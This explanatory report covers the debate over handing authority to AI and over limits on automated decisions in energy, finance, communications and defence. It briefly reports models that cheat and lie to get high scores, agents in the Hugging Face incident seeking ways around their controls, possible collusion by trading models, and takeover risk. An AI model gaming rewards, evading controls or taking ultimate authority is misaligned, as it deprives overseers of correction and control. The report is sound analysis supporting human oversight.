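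Another commenter thinks it could plausibly be right to trust AI systems with control even while there is a serious chance that they are scheming against people. That makes sense only if the alternatives are more dangerous. For example, handing over control with a 20 per cent chance of disaster would be better than keeping it with a 30 per cent chance. But the conclusion depends completely on those two numbers, and nobody knows how to estimate either well.

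*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that a handover might not be permanent. The AI systems might return control because they had met their minimal goals, or because they judged that people had made a mistake, perhaps by acting without broad agreement. This is possible, but people could recover their authority only if the AI agreed, so the AI would still have ultimate authority.

#### Who checks the recipient?

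The argument assumes that people are too limited to control a system but able to tell that it is well aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could verify that alignment. The problem is serious because an error in the check would be permanent, and a power-seeking system would have strong reason to pass.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped invent a standard method for training language models, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This estimate supports the fear that control will fail. But he also argues that training now produces models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. If he is right, there is no well-aligned AI to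 receive a planned transfer of authority.

Supporters of handover could reply that people need to check only a modest AI, which could then check a slightly more capable one, and so on. Errors would accumulate along the way. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing on good alignment, the chance of ten successes in a row would be

0.95^10 = 0.60

or about 60 per cent. People could improve these odds by inspecting each generation, but they would then still be exercising the control that was supposed to be impossible.

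Even if humans cannot keep control forever, they might keep it for another ten years. A society that gave it up today would lose the chance to first gather evidence about which AI systems deserve trust.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the claim that human control of AI must fail. It describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The Hugging Face incident shows that a leading developer can fail to apply protections it already has, though it does not refute the paper's view.

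Researchers could test the prediction that control will fail by having people, or weaker models, supervise stronger models and try to catch planted sabotage. If the share they caught fell steeply as the gap in ability widened, the prediction would look more likely. If the share levelled off, control might last much longer. These experiments can use only existing systems, so applying the results to far more capable ones would remain a guess.

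### The dispute in late 2026

AI companies began to quarrel publicly over these arguments in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI executive Dean Ball told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls companies and governing bodies, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said people accepted this future because they thought it was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. He published an essay version of the talk in November.

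Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected several responses and reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike denied and disavowed the silent consensus. Apollo Research warned about the risks of a handoff and wanted companies to tell the government how much of the relevant work they had automated. Such reports would help whichever side is right, because a government can't decide whether to stop a gradual transfer it can't see.

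Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay published on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Wang thought a future with more human agency was possible, but probably only if the whole industry left its default path. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian agreed with most of this but objected that Wang never said Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it do so. Fithian proposed that companies immediately stop training new frontier models and that an international agreement including China be negotiated.

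#### Anthropic's position

Three days later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with chief executive Dario Amodei believed humans would and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* notes that the report relied on unnamed sources. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the report, saying that Amodei had consistently supported human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

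Amodei answered in a long post, much of which appears in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called turning governance over to AI a terrible idea. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it decides better and faster than democracy, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI".

Amodei also distinguished governing from automating tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks letting AI do larger tasks in medicine, transport and energy could save many lives, but he wants caution, and perhaps limits, where AI builds the next generation of AI. Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Amodei therefore accepts delegating a great deal of authority to AI but rejects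 giving it ultimate authority, although he does not use those terms.

*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. It also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety support handover, but this is one observer's impression and, even if exact, would not show what Amodei himself thinks. Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. He considers the Axios report uncharitable and suspects that its talk of "top AI executives" largely reflects a line that OpenAI often promotes. Unnamed sources at a competitor would have an obvious interest in the story. On the public evidence, Amodei opposes government by AI, but his colleagues' views are uncertain.

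#### Is there another plan?

A company can sincerely reject handover and still be heading towards it. Mowshowitz argues that, apart from not building superintelligent AI at all, every alternative he knows of either involves something worse or would soon collapse. He says most AI companies know handover is a bad solution but have nothing better, and he wonders what Amodei's "democratic control" would mean in practice.

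The most specific alternative Mowshowitz discusses comes from computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in charge by using AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak admits that AI development is not currently on course to achieve this. According to Mowshowitz, the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

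OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a similar limit on 30 November. As Business Standard describes it, society would restrict how far superintelligent systems could exceed human intelligence, and developers would need safeguards in place before crossing each threshold. This would answer Mowshowitz only if people could measure the thresholds and make every developer respect them.

Mowshowitz argues persuasively that nobody has yet shown how people could stay in control of a superintelligence. But this does not support handing over a power grid, because a grid company can balance loads with a weaker system that its engineers can test and replace. The company would still be exposed to attack if somebody else lost control of a far more capable AI, but giving its own AI final authority would do little to prevent that.

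### The United Arab Emirates' plan

The government of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will run 50 per cent of the public sector, according to Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026). The percentage gives little indication of who has final authority.

Half of a public sector could mean half of its departments, services or transactions. If half of all transactions were licence renewals and similar paperwork, agents could handle that half without making any controversial decisions. But agents that handled only 1 per cent of transactions could have enormous power if those included every decision to cut off electricity or cancel a residence permit.

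The newspaper does not report that the government has given up its power to overrule or remove the agents, so on present evidence the plan looks like delegation. It would become a handover if ministries could no longer suspend the agents without also suspending essential services, or could not stop them from extending their own permissions.

Practices at HelpAG, an Emirati cybersecurity company, suggest how delegation might work. Its chief executive told Khaleej Times that an agent should have only one task. The company uses other agents to supervise its agents, while a person keeps final accountability. But a person can be accountable for agents without controlling them. In the same article, a manager at the security company Delinea claims that agents already outnumber people 46 to 1, and an official accountable for that many would have little time to check each one's work. Both companies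 sell security services, so they have an interest in how people see these risks.

The plan could also weaken the public even if it remained revocable. The rulers of the seven emirates inherit their positions, and agents that reliably obeyed ministers would replace some of the clerks and officials who can now delay an unjust order or warn the people it affects.

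## Limits on automated decisions in energy, finance and communications

A ministry that adopts AI agents has to decide what the agents may do alone and who can stop them. Operators of power stations, stock exchanges and data networks faced the same questions about simpler automation decades ago. Their experience, including some expensive failures, helps show which limits would still work if an AI made the decisions.

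### Energy: a separate system that shuts the plant down

In the furnace of a gas-fired power station, a main controller continuously adjusts the supply of gas and air. If the flame goes out while gas keeps flowing, the furnace can fill with gas and explode. Engineers don't rely on the main controller to prevent this, because its own mistake may have put out the flame. They install a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves whose only job is to bring the plant to a safe state. A typical one works like this:

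1. Three flame detectors, separate from the main controller's sensors, monitor the burner.
2. A separate computer, the logic solver, compares their signals. If at least two report that the flame has gone out, it orders a shutdown.
3. The logic solver cuts the electricity that holds the fuel valves open, and springs push the valves shut. A power failure has the same effect.
4. The valves stay shut, whatever the main controller commands, until staff reset the system and blow air through the furnace to clear the gas.

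The two-out-of-three rule is a compromise between missed dangers and false alarms. If each detector independently has a 1 per cent chance of missing a lost flame, the chance that at least two miss it is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 1 in 3,400. A system that shut down on a single detector's signal would miss only one lost flame in a million. But if each detector also had a 1 per cent chance of giving a false alarm, that system would have about a 3 per cent chance of shutting down a healthy plant, compared with 1 in 3,400 under the two-out-of-three rule. Soot on all three lenses would make the real figures worse, since it is a common cause.

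IEC 61508, the main international standard for such systems, grades them by reliability. A system at the third of its four levels must fail less than once per 1,000 times it is needed. Engineers can support a claim of that reliability because the logic is short enough to check thoroughly and staff can test each detector and valve separately. Nobody can yet check a language model this way.

A safety instrumented system can act without identifying why the main controller failed. If an AI ran a furnace, the system would close the valves whether the AI was mistaken, deceived or misaligned. This works because a furnace, unlike a power grid, is safe when it is off.

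The protection also depends on keeping the safety system separate. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the safety controllers and tried to reprogram them. The security company FireEye, which named the malware Triton, reported that the controllers shut the plant down after a check between their redundant processors failed. A physical key switch could have blocked the reprogramming, but it was in the programming position. More careful intruders might have disabled the protection without anyone noticing. An AI agent with access to the computers that engineers use to program safety controllers would have the same opportunity.

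### What the security agencies advise

In the joint guidance of December 2025, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that language models can invent plausible but false information. The agencies do not object to automatic safety decisions in general. They count some safety instrumented systems as AI in a broad sense, because these systems make decisions with fixed algorithms. A language model could still summarise the alarms after a shutdown without deciding whether to shut down.

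For AI elsewhere in a plant, the agencies recommend several ways to limit the harm from a failure:

- Connections: send data out of the OT network to the AI, without giving the AI a permanent way in.
- Fallback: decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.
- Intervention points: where an AI changes control logic, use safety thresholds or a second sensor's readings to bring in a person.
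- Staff: train operators to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings or what they can see and hear.
- Suppliers: require contracts that let the plant's operator switch AI features off.
- Incidents: include in emergency plans how to bypass or replace the AI.

The supplier clause matters because a company may acquire AI without choosing to. The American National Standards Institute warns of vulnerabilities in AI components bundled with commercial operational technology products.

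The agencies also want companies to compare an AI's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 500 transformers a day, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing a fault that day. A real fault appears about once every 20 days. If the model wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy transformers, it raises about five false alarms a day, or 100 for every real fault. Operators would soon have good reason to ignore its alarms.

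CISA and its partners rely heavily on human oversight, but they admit that problems can escalate before operators notice an active AI's mistake. Their advice on fallback and separate sensors therefore seems more dependable than their advice to keep operators involved. The guidance is voluntary, so companies may ignore all of it.

A fallback threshold also fails if the AI's output is wrong but looks normal. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns that an AI may keep producing plausible results after someone has tampered with its data or its settings have drifted. It recommends monitoring the model's version, the quality of its inputs and changes in the pattern of its anomaly scores.

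Conventional software has failed silently too. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working without alerting anyone. According to the joint US and Canadian investigation, as lines sagged into trees and disconnected, the operators did not realise that their alarms had failed. Relays elsewhere then disconnected overloaded lines, as their settings required, and the spreading failure cut power to an estimated 50 million people. A simple independent test signal, sent every minute, could have shown that the alarms had failed.

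### Bounded deployment

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommend "bounded deployment" as the default for safety-critical or irreversible actions. This approach limits an AI system's authority, its connections and the damage its mistakes can do. The methods include narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval and a way to reverse changes.

Their example of a hypothetical transmission company shows what these limits could achieve. An attacker misleads the company's AI assistant, and an operator follows the assistant's unsafe advice. This may change protection settings and put stress on neighbouring systems. The company is also slow to find the cause, because nobody is sure whether the company or the supplier is responsible.

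Bounded deployment could interrupt this chain in several places. The company could let the assistant read protection settings but not change them, configure other tools to reject its output until somebody had checked the source, and have staff rehearse a procedure for isolating it. But none of these limits would stop the operator from carrying out the unsafe switching herself. To prevent that, the company would need an independent check on every switching command, including those that people enter.

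There is still little evidence for the approach. Of the sources Thapa and colleagues reviewed, 157 concern new abilities to attack or defend infrastructure, while only 23 concern failures that spread between systems. They also list architectures for bounded deployment as future research. Their recommendation is sensibly cautious, but nobody has yet shown how well it works in a busy control room.

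#### Turning advice into rules for the grid

Owners of the North American bulk grid must follow NERC CIP, a set of cybersecurity standards. These cover some matters relevant to AI, such as access, change control and recovery. But Suhail Ahmad Rana, a co-developer of the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), claims that no mandatory standard governs the integrity of AI models, their gradual drift, attacks designed to mislead them, or the influence of their output on operators.

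AAIGF-E, published as a preprint in April 2026, is meant to fill that gap with 111 controls in 11 areas of risk. It would supplement NERC CIP without replacing it. The controls apply to AI used for tasks such as forecasting demand and assessing what would happen if part of the grid failed. They cover seven stages of a system's life, which Rana lists as govern, design, implement, assure, monitor, respond and recover.

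A detailed list gives auditors something to check, but the number of controls is a poor measure of protection. A company could satisfy 110 of them and still be unable to run the grid without its AI. Rana also sells advice on AI governance, so he has a financial interest in the gap looking large. But EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, also sees a need. It has its own framework, SAFERai.power, and warns that without a shared one every company must invent its own approach.

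*Securing the Grid While Adopting AI*, an article in the trade publication T&D World, makes a simpler proposal based on levels of autonomy. An AI could prepare a switching plan for an operator to approve. It could act without approval only in fault scenarios that people had authorised beforehand, for example to isolate a damaged section of a local network and restore supply around it, and a person could still override it. No system connected to the bulk grid could be fully autonomous. This is one writer's recommendation, but a regulator could enforce it more easily than a general demand for human oversight.

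### Finance: limits on orders, markets and payments

Trading software may buy and sell shares thousands of times a second without human approval. In the United States, the market access rule, which took effect in 2011, requires brokers to check each order automatically before it reaches an exchange. The checks must reject orders that are obviously wrong in price or size, appear to be duplicates, or would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit. As with a protective relay, people set the limits beforehand and a machine enforces them.

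#### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explained the loss in its 2013 order against the company.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In July it updated the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a software flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never removed. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

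When the market opened, the flag triggered Power Peg on the eighth server. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the code that counted the shares in 2005 and had not retested Power Peg, so it kept sending orders. The router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

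Several possible stops failed:

- Warnings: before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- Limits: the account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could block new orders.
- Monitoring: the main tool for tracking the firm's positions relied on people to notice a problem and sent no automatic alerts.
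- Emergency response: staff had no adequate written procedures for a major technical failure and tried to diagnose the problem while the router kept trading.

In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well, which increased the losses. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty.

A limit on each order would have done little at Knight, because the danger came from the number of orders. The firm needed a cap on its total position that automatically blocked further trading. An AI agent that made thousands of individually reasonable payments would likewise need a cap on their total. EU rules now also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. This function is useful only if somebody has the authority to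 use it before understanding the cause, since a delay can be expensive. Knight lost another $10 million for every minute it spent on diagnosis.

#### Pausing a whole market

Circuit breakers halt trading across the market when prices fall very far. In the United States, the trigger is how far the S&P 500, an index of large companies, has dropped since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
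|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

These halts give people time to find information and reconsider. US exchanges used them four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The breakers respond to prices, so they work the same way whether people, simple algorithms or AI agents are selling. But they would not have saved Knight, because the market as a whole barely moved while Knight was buying some stocks and selling others.

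A badly chosen limit can also cause the panic it is supposed to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. As prices approached a threshold, investors had reason to sell before trading stopped. The circuit breakers closed the market early on two days in the first week, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators then suspended the system. AI agents that learned the thresholds could react the same way, but faster.

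#### Two people for one payment

Banks commonly require one person to enter a large payment and another to approve it, a practice called dual authorisation. It protects against theft, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and against mistakes that the second person is likely to notice.

In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but it also sent them almost $900 million of its own money. The bank required three people to approve the payment. According to a 2021 court judgment, staff had to fill in three fields on the payment screen to keep the loan's principal inside the bank, but they filled in only one. All three people believed this was correct, so the second and third checks repeated the first person's mistake. A court at first let lenders who had refused to return the money keep about $500 million, but an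 appeal court reversed that decision in 2022.

The Citibank case was a common-cause failure among people. If an AI agent prepared a payment, a copy of that agent would be a similarly weak second check. A better check would start from different information. The approver could, for example, work out the expected amount from the loan contract before seeing the payment screen.

#### What financial authorities expect from AI agents

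The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned about more autonomous trading systems in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025). Firms using similar models might make similar trades and so deepen a market shock. Models might also learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely, or might collude without anyone intending it. In these last two cases, unlike at Knight, the software would be making a profit and might stay within every limit on its own orders, so a regulator would have to look for the pattern across the whole market.

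The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, drew attention in October 2025 to financial firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers. It also found that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI use. Authorities would therefore find it hard to say how many banks had given similar agents similar powers.

In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and Desai asked a ChatGPT reasoning model to manage a bank's cash during a simulated day. The agent had to keep a reserve for unexpected payments while avoiding long delays, and its recommendations closely matched cautious practice. The scenarios were simple and involved no real money, so they are better evidence that an agent could advise a cash manager than that it could replace one. If an agent did make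 payments itself, the bank could cap the total sent each hour.

### Communications: changes that block their own repair

Automatic systems do much of the routine work in communications networks. They send traffic around a broken cable, remove faulty servers from service and copy new settings to thousands of machines. No team could do this by hand fast enough. To guard against errors, operators usually use tools to check commands before they run, introduce changes gradually and keep ways to undo them. Two large outages show how these protections can fail.

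#### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, the company's head of infrastructure, explained the cause the next day in *More details about the October 4 outage*. During routine maintenance, staff issued a command to measure the capacity of the network that links Facebook's data centres, and it accidentally disconnected the whole network. Facebook had an audit tool to stop dangerous commands, but a bug prevented it from stopping this one.

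An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's domain name system (DNS) servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses computers use, ran at smaller sites. Any site that could not reach the data centres was programmed to treat its own connection as faulty and stop announcing the routes other networks used to reach it. This is sensible when one site has a problem and others can take over, but this time every site lost its connection, so they all stopped announcing their routes.

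Engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal network, and many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate depended on DNS servers that were also unreachable. The company had to send people to the buildings, but it had made these hard to enter, and the equipment inside hard to modify, to protect against intruders. Janardhan thought this trade-off was worthwhile, since the extra security helps every day and such outages should be rare. The company had often rehearsed large failures, which helped it restore services safely, but it had never rehearsed losing the entire network between its data centres.

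#### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other organisations, so its failures quickly reach other sectors. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region disrupted services that ranged from messaging apps to British banks. AWS traced it to the software that maintains DNS records for DynamoDB, a widely used database. One program writes plans that say which servers should receive traffic, and three copies of another program, called enactors, put the plans into effect. According to the company's published summary, events unfolded in this order:

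1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, but then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, a second enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The delayed enactor finally applied its plan over the newer one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The second enactor's clean-up deleted this plan because it was so old, which left the database with no address at all.

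The system was left in an inconsistent state, and no enactor could apply a new plan, so staff had to repair it by hand. AWS ran three enactors in case one failed, but all three followed the same procedure, and the failure came from an interaction between two of them.

Staff also had to get some internal tools working again before they could continue the repair. They restored the database's address in under three hours, but other automatic systems had fallen behind. The system that manages AWS's physical servers took on so much delayed work at once that it made almost no progress, and engineers had no established procedure for this. Elsewhere, health checks repeatedly removed working equipment from service and put it back. Engineers eventually switched off one of these automatic responses. Customers could not start new virtual servers normally until about 14 hours after the outage began.

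AWS turned off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could add protections. It also promised to limit how much capacity the health checks could remove at once. A similar limit, on the size of each operator's step, helped in RAND's simulated grid.

### What carries over to AI

Knight, Facebook and AWS all suffered failures of conventional automation. No AI agent chose the trades or the network changes, so these cases don't show how often AI would fail. Two lessons still apply to AI. A fast system can spread an error before people understand it, and safeguards are weak when they depend on the system they protect.

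The Facebook case is especially relevant to a company that relies on a dispatcher AI. If staff needed the AI to read the network map, find passwords or write repair instructions, they would lose their means of fixing it when it failed. They would need maps, credentials and communications that worked without it. The Knight and AWS cases show that shutdowns and rollbacks also need testing, because the old version may be broken and the backlog may overwhelm the restored system.

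AI could also have shortened these failures. A good assistant might have connected Knight's 97 emails with the missing code before the market opened, even without permission to trade. But some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident looked for ways around their controls, which Power Peg did not do, so a limit that is good enough for ordinary software may be too weak for an agent that can write its own software.

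### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, turns some of these precautions into legal duties. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The maker must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, build in automatic logging, and make the system accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. It must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

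These duties apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Most systems already in service when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so a utility could run an older AI system for years without meeting the duties.

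The scope of the term "safety component" is also unclear. The Act's definition includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to describe a dispatcher AI. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect people or the infrastructure but are not needed to run it, such as water-pressure monitors. The rule might therefore not cover a dispatcher AI that a grid needs to run, although the AI's failure would do far more damage than a monitor's. The infrastructure category also does not mention trading systems or payments, though the Act separately covers some financial uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness.

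The Act does not ban AI from making safety decisions. A company could lawfully use a language model as a safety component if it met all the requirements, although CISA and its partners, including the German and Dutch cybersecurity agencies, strongly advise against it. The Act requires that people be able to stop such a system, but it does not expressly require the company to retain the staff, skills and older equipment it would need to keep the service running afterwards.

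## Limits on automated decisions in defence

The EU AI Act exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Limits on military AI come instead from armed forces' own rules, national laws, contracts with suppliers and agreements between states. They apply to three decisions that people often discuss as if they were one:

- Nuclear use: whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Nobody can reverse this decision, and a mistake could kill millions of people.
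- Starting a major operation: whether to invade a country, for instance, or bomb its air bases. Governments usually have days or weeks to prepare.
- Target engagement: whether a weapon that a commander has already put into action should fire at a particular object. There may be only seconds to decide.

A rule that suits one defence decision can be useless for another. If a president had to approve every shot, a ship could not defend itself against a missile. But being excellent at shooting down missiles does not qualify software to help decide whether to start a war.

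### Keys, codes and the authority to launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no other official has to agree. But the president cannot launch a missile alone. He must identify himself to officers at a military command centre, using a code from a card he keeps near him. They send a coded message to the launch crews. In an underground launch centre, two officers check the message against codes from a locked safe and turn their switches together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally, officers in a second launch centre must also check the message and turn their switches.

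This two-person rule stops a single officer from firing a missile through madness, bribery or error. Coded locks called permissive action links protect against a group that seizes a weapon. They prevent the weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by higher command, and some designs disable the weapon after several wrong guesses. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, many of which were within easy reach of allied forces.

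These safeguards separate the ability to launch from the authority to launch. The president must authorise a launch, and the crews who control the equipment do not hold all the codes needed to carry it out. Britain's missile submarines are widely reported to have no code locks, so their crews could physically launch without a code from London. Britain relies instead on the crews' discipline and on procedures that involve several people.

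Safeguards separate the ability to issue a valid launch message from the ability to operate the missiles. An AI that could do both would remove that separation. Giving each of the two switches to a copy of the same model would not restore the protection, because the copies would have the same flaws.

Neither safeguard protects against a president who gives a terrible order, or a sensible president who has been misled. A president with ten minutes to respond to a reported attack depends heavily on the people or software that prepared the report. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review therefore promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it.

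### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding between them on military AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as telling CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

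These two commitments differ in scope. Taken literally, the one about "any military decisions" would forbid a ship's gun from firing automatically at an incoming missile, while the one about "major military actions" would allow it. Bessent later said in the same interview that no major operation should begin without human involvement, which suggests he meant the narrower commitment.

Even that agreement is vague, and according to VOA it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. An officer who accepts a machine's plan after 15 seconds is "involved" but may control very little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear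 limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, which is difficult. An inspector can count missiles but cannot tell from a command system's software whether officers will question its advice, and a government could change the settings after the inspection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

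The understanding still has some value. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump himself spoke of "joint guardrails", which gives diplomats on both sides something to build on. But a military planner could not yet use the understanding to decide whether a particular system is allowed.

### Which limits are in force

A narrower and clearer statement came earlier, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the statement and the Chinese government's summary of the meeting repeated it, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The statement is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and it does not cover conventional war.

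The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. It called for more consultations, and such resolutions do not bind states. *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major Military Actions* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a ban on autonomous weapons in November 2026. The existing laws of war, which are binding, require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants whether a person or a program aims the weapon, but they do not require a person to aim it.

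The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, is the most detailed of these texts. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews in urgent cases.

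| Text | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Published by both governments, but not legally binding |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | "Major military actions", with no definition | No written text |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | Adopted, but not binding |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Autonomous weapons in the US armed forces | Binding within the department; Trump ordered a new version in June 2026 |
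| US Senate defence bill for 2027 | Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch | Approved by a Senate committee in June 2026 |

The directive binds the armed forces only as long as the government keeps it. On 5 June 2026, Trump told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI quickly and to update the directive within 90 days, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). That deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

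### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

A law would be harder to change than a directive. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills. The Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act aims to preserve human judgment and accountability. The Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act aims to keep service members' skills from fading as AI takes over more work. Frudd reported in late November that Congress had passed neither bill. But the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of Kelly's material into its draft of the annual defence bill.

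Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out what that draft would require of an autonomous weapon. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or end its action, and take manual control if it fails. The weapon must also give them enough data to monitor it and must record how it selected targets. The department would have to record failures and near misses. The draft would prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

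The draft is weak on targeting. If a president has minutes to choose among three strike plans that an AI has drawn up, he decides whether to launch, but the AI has largely determined which cities are in danger.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, is stricter about conventional weapons than the Senate committee's text. According to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*, it would ban the department from firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. The committee's text would let a weapon select and attack a target by itself if somebody could stop it. This allows faster weapons, but it gives little protection when the attack finishes before the operator can react.

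The Pentagon is meanwhile trying to buy many more such weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. He said purchasing cannot keep up with changes on the battlefield (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). The command will probably not exist for another year, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Until then, Project Agincourt will bring troops, engineers and companies together to adapt weapons quickly. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will also set up its own command beneath the new one.

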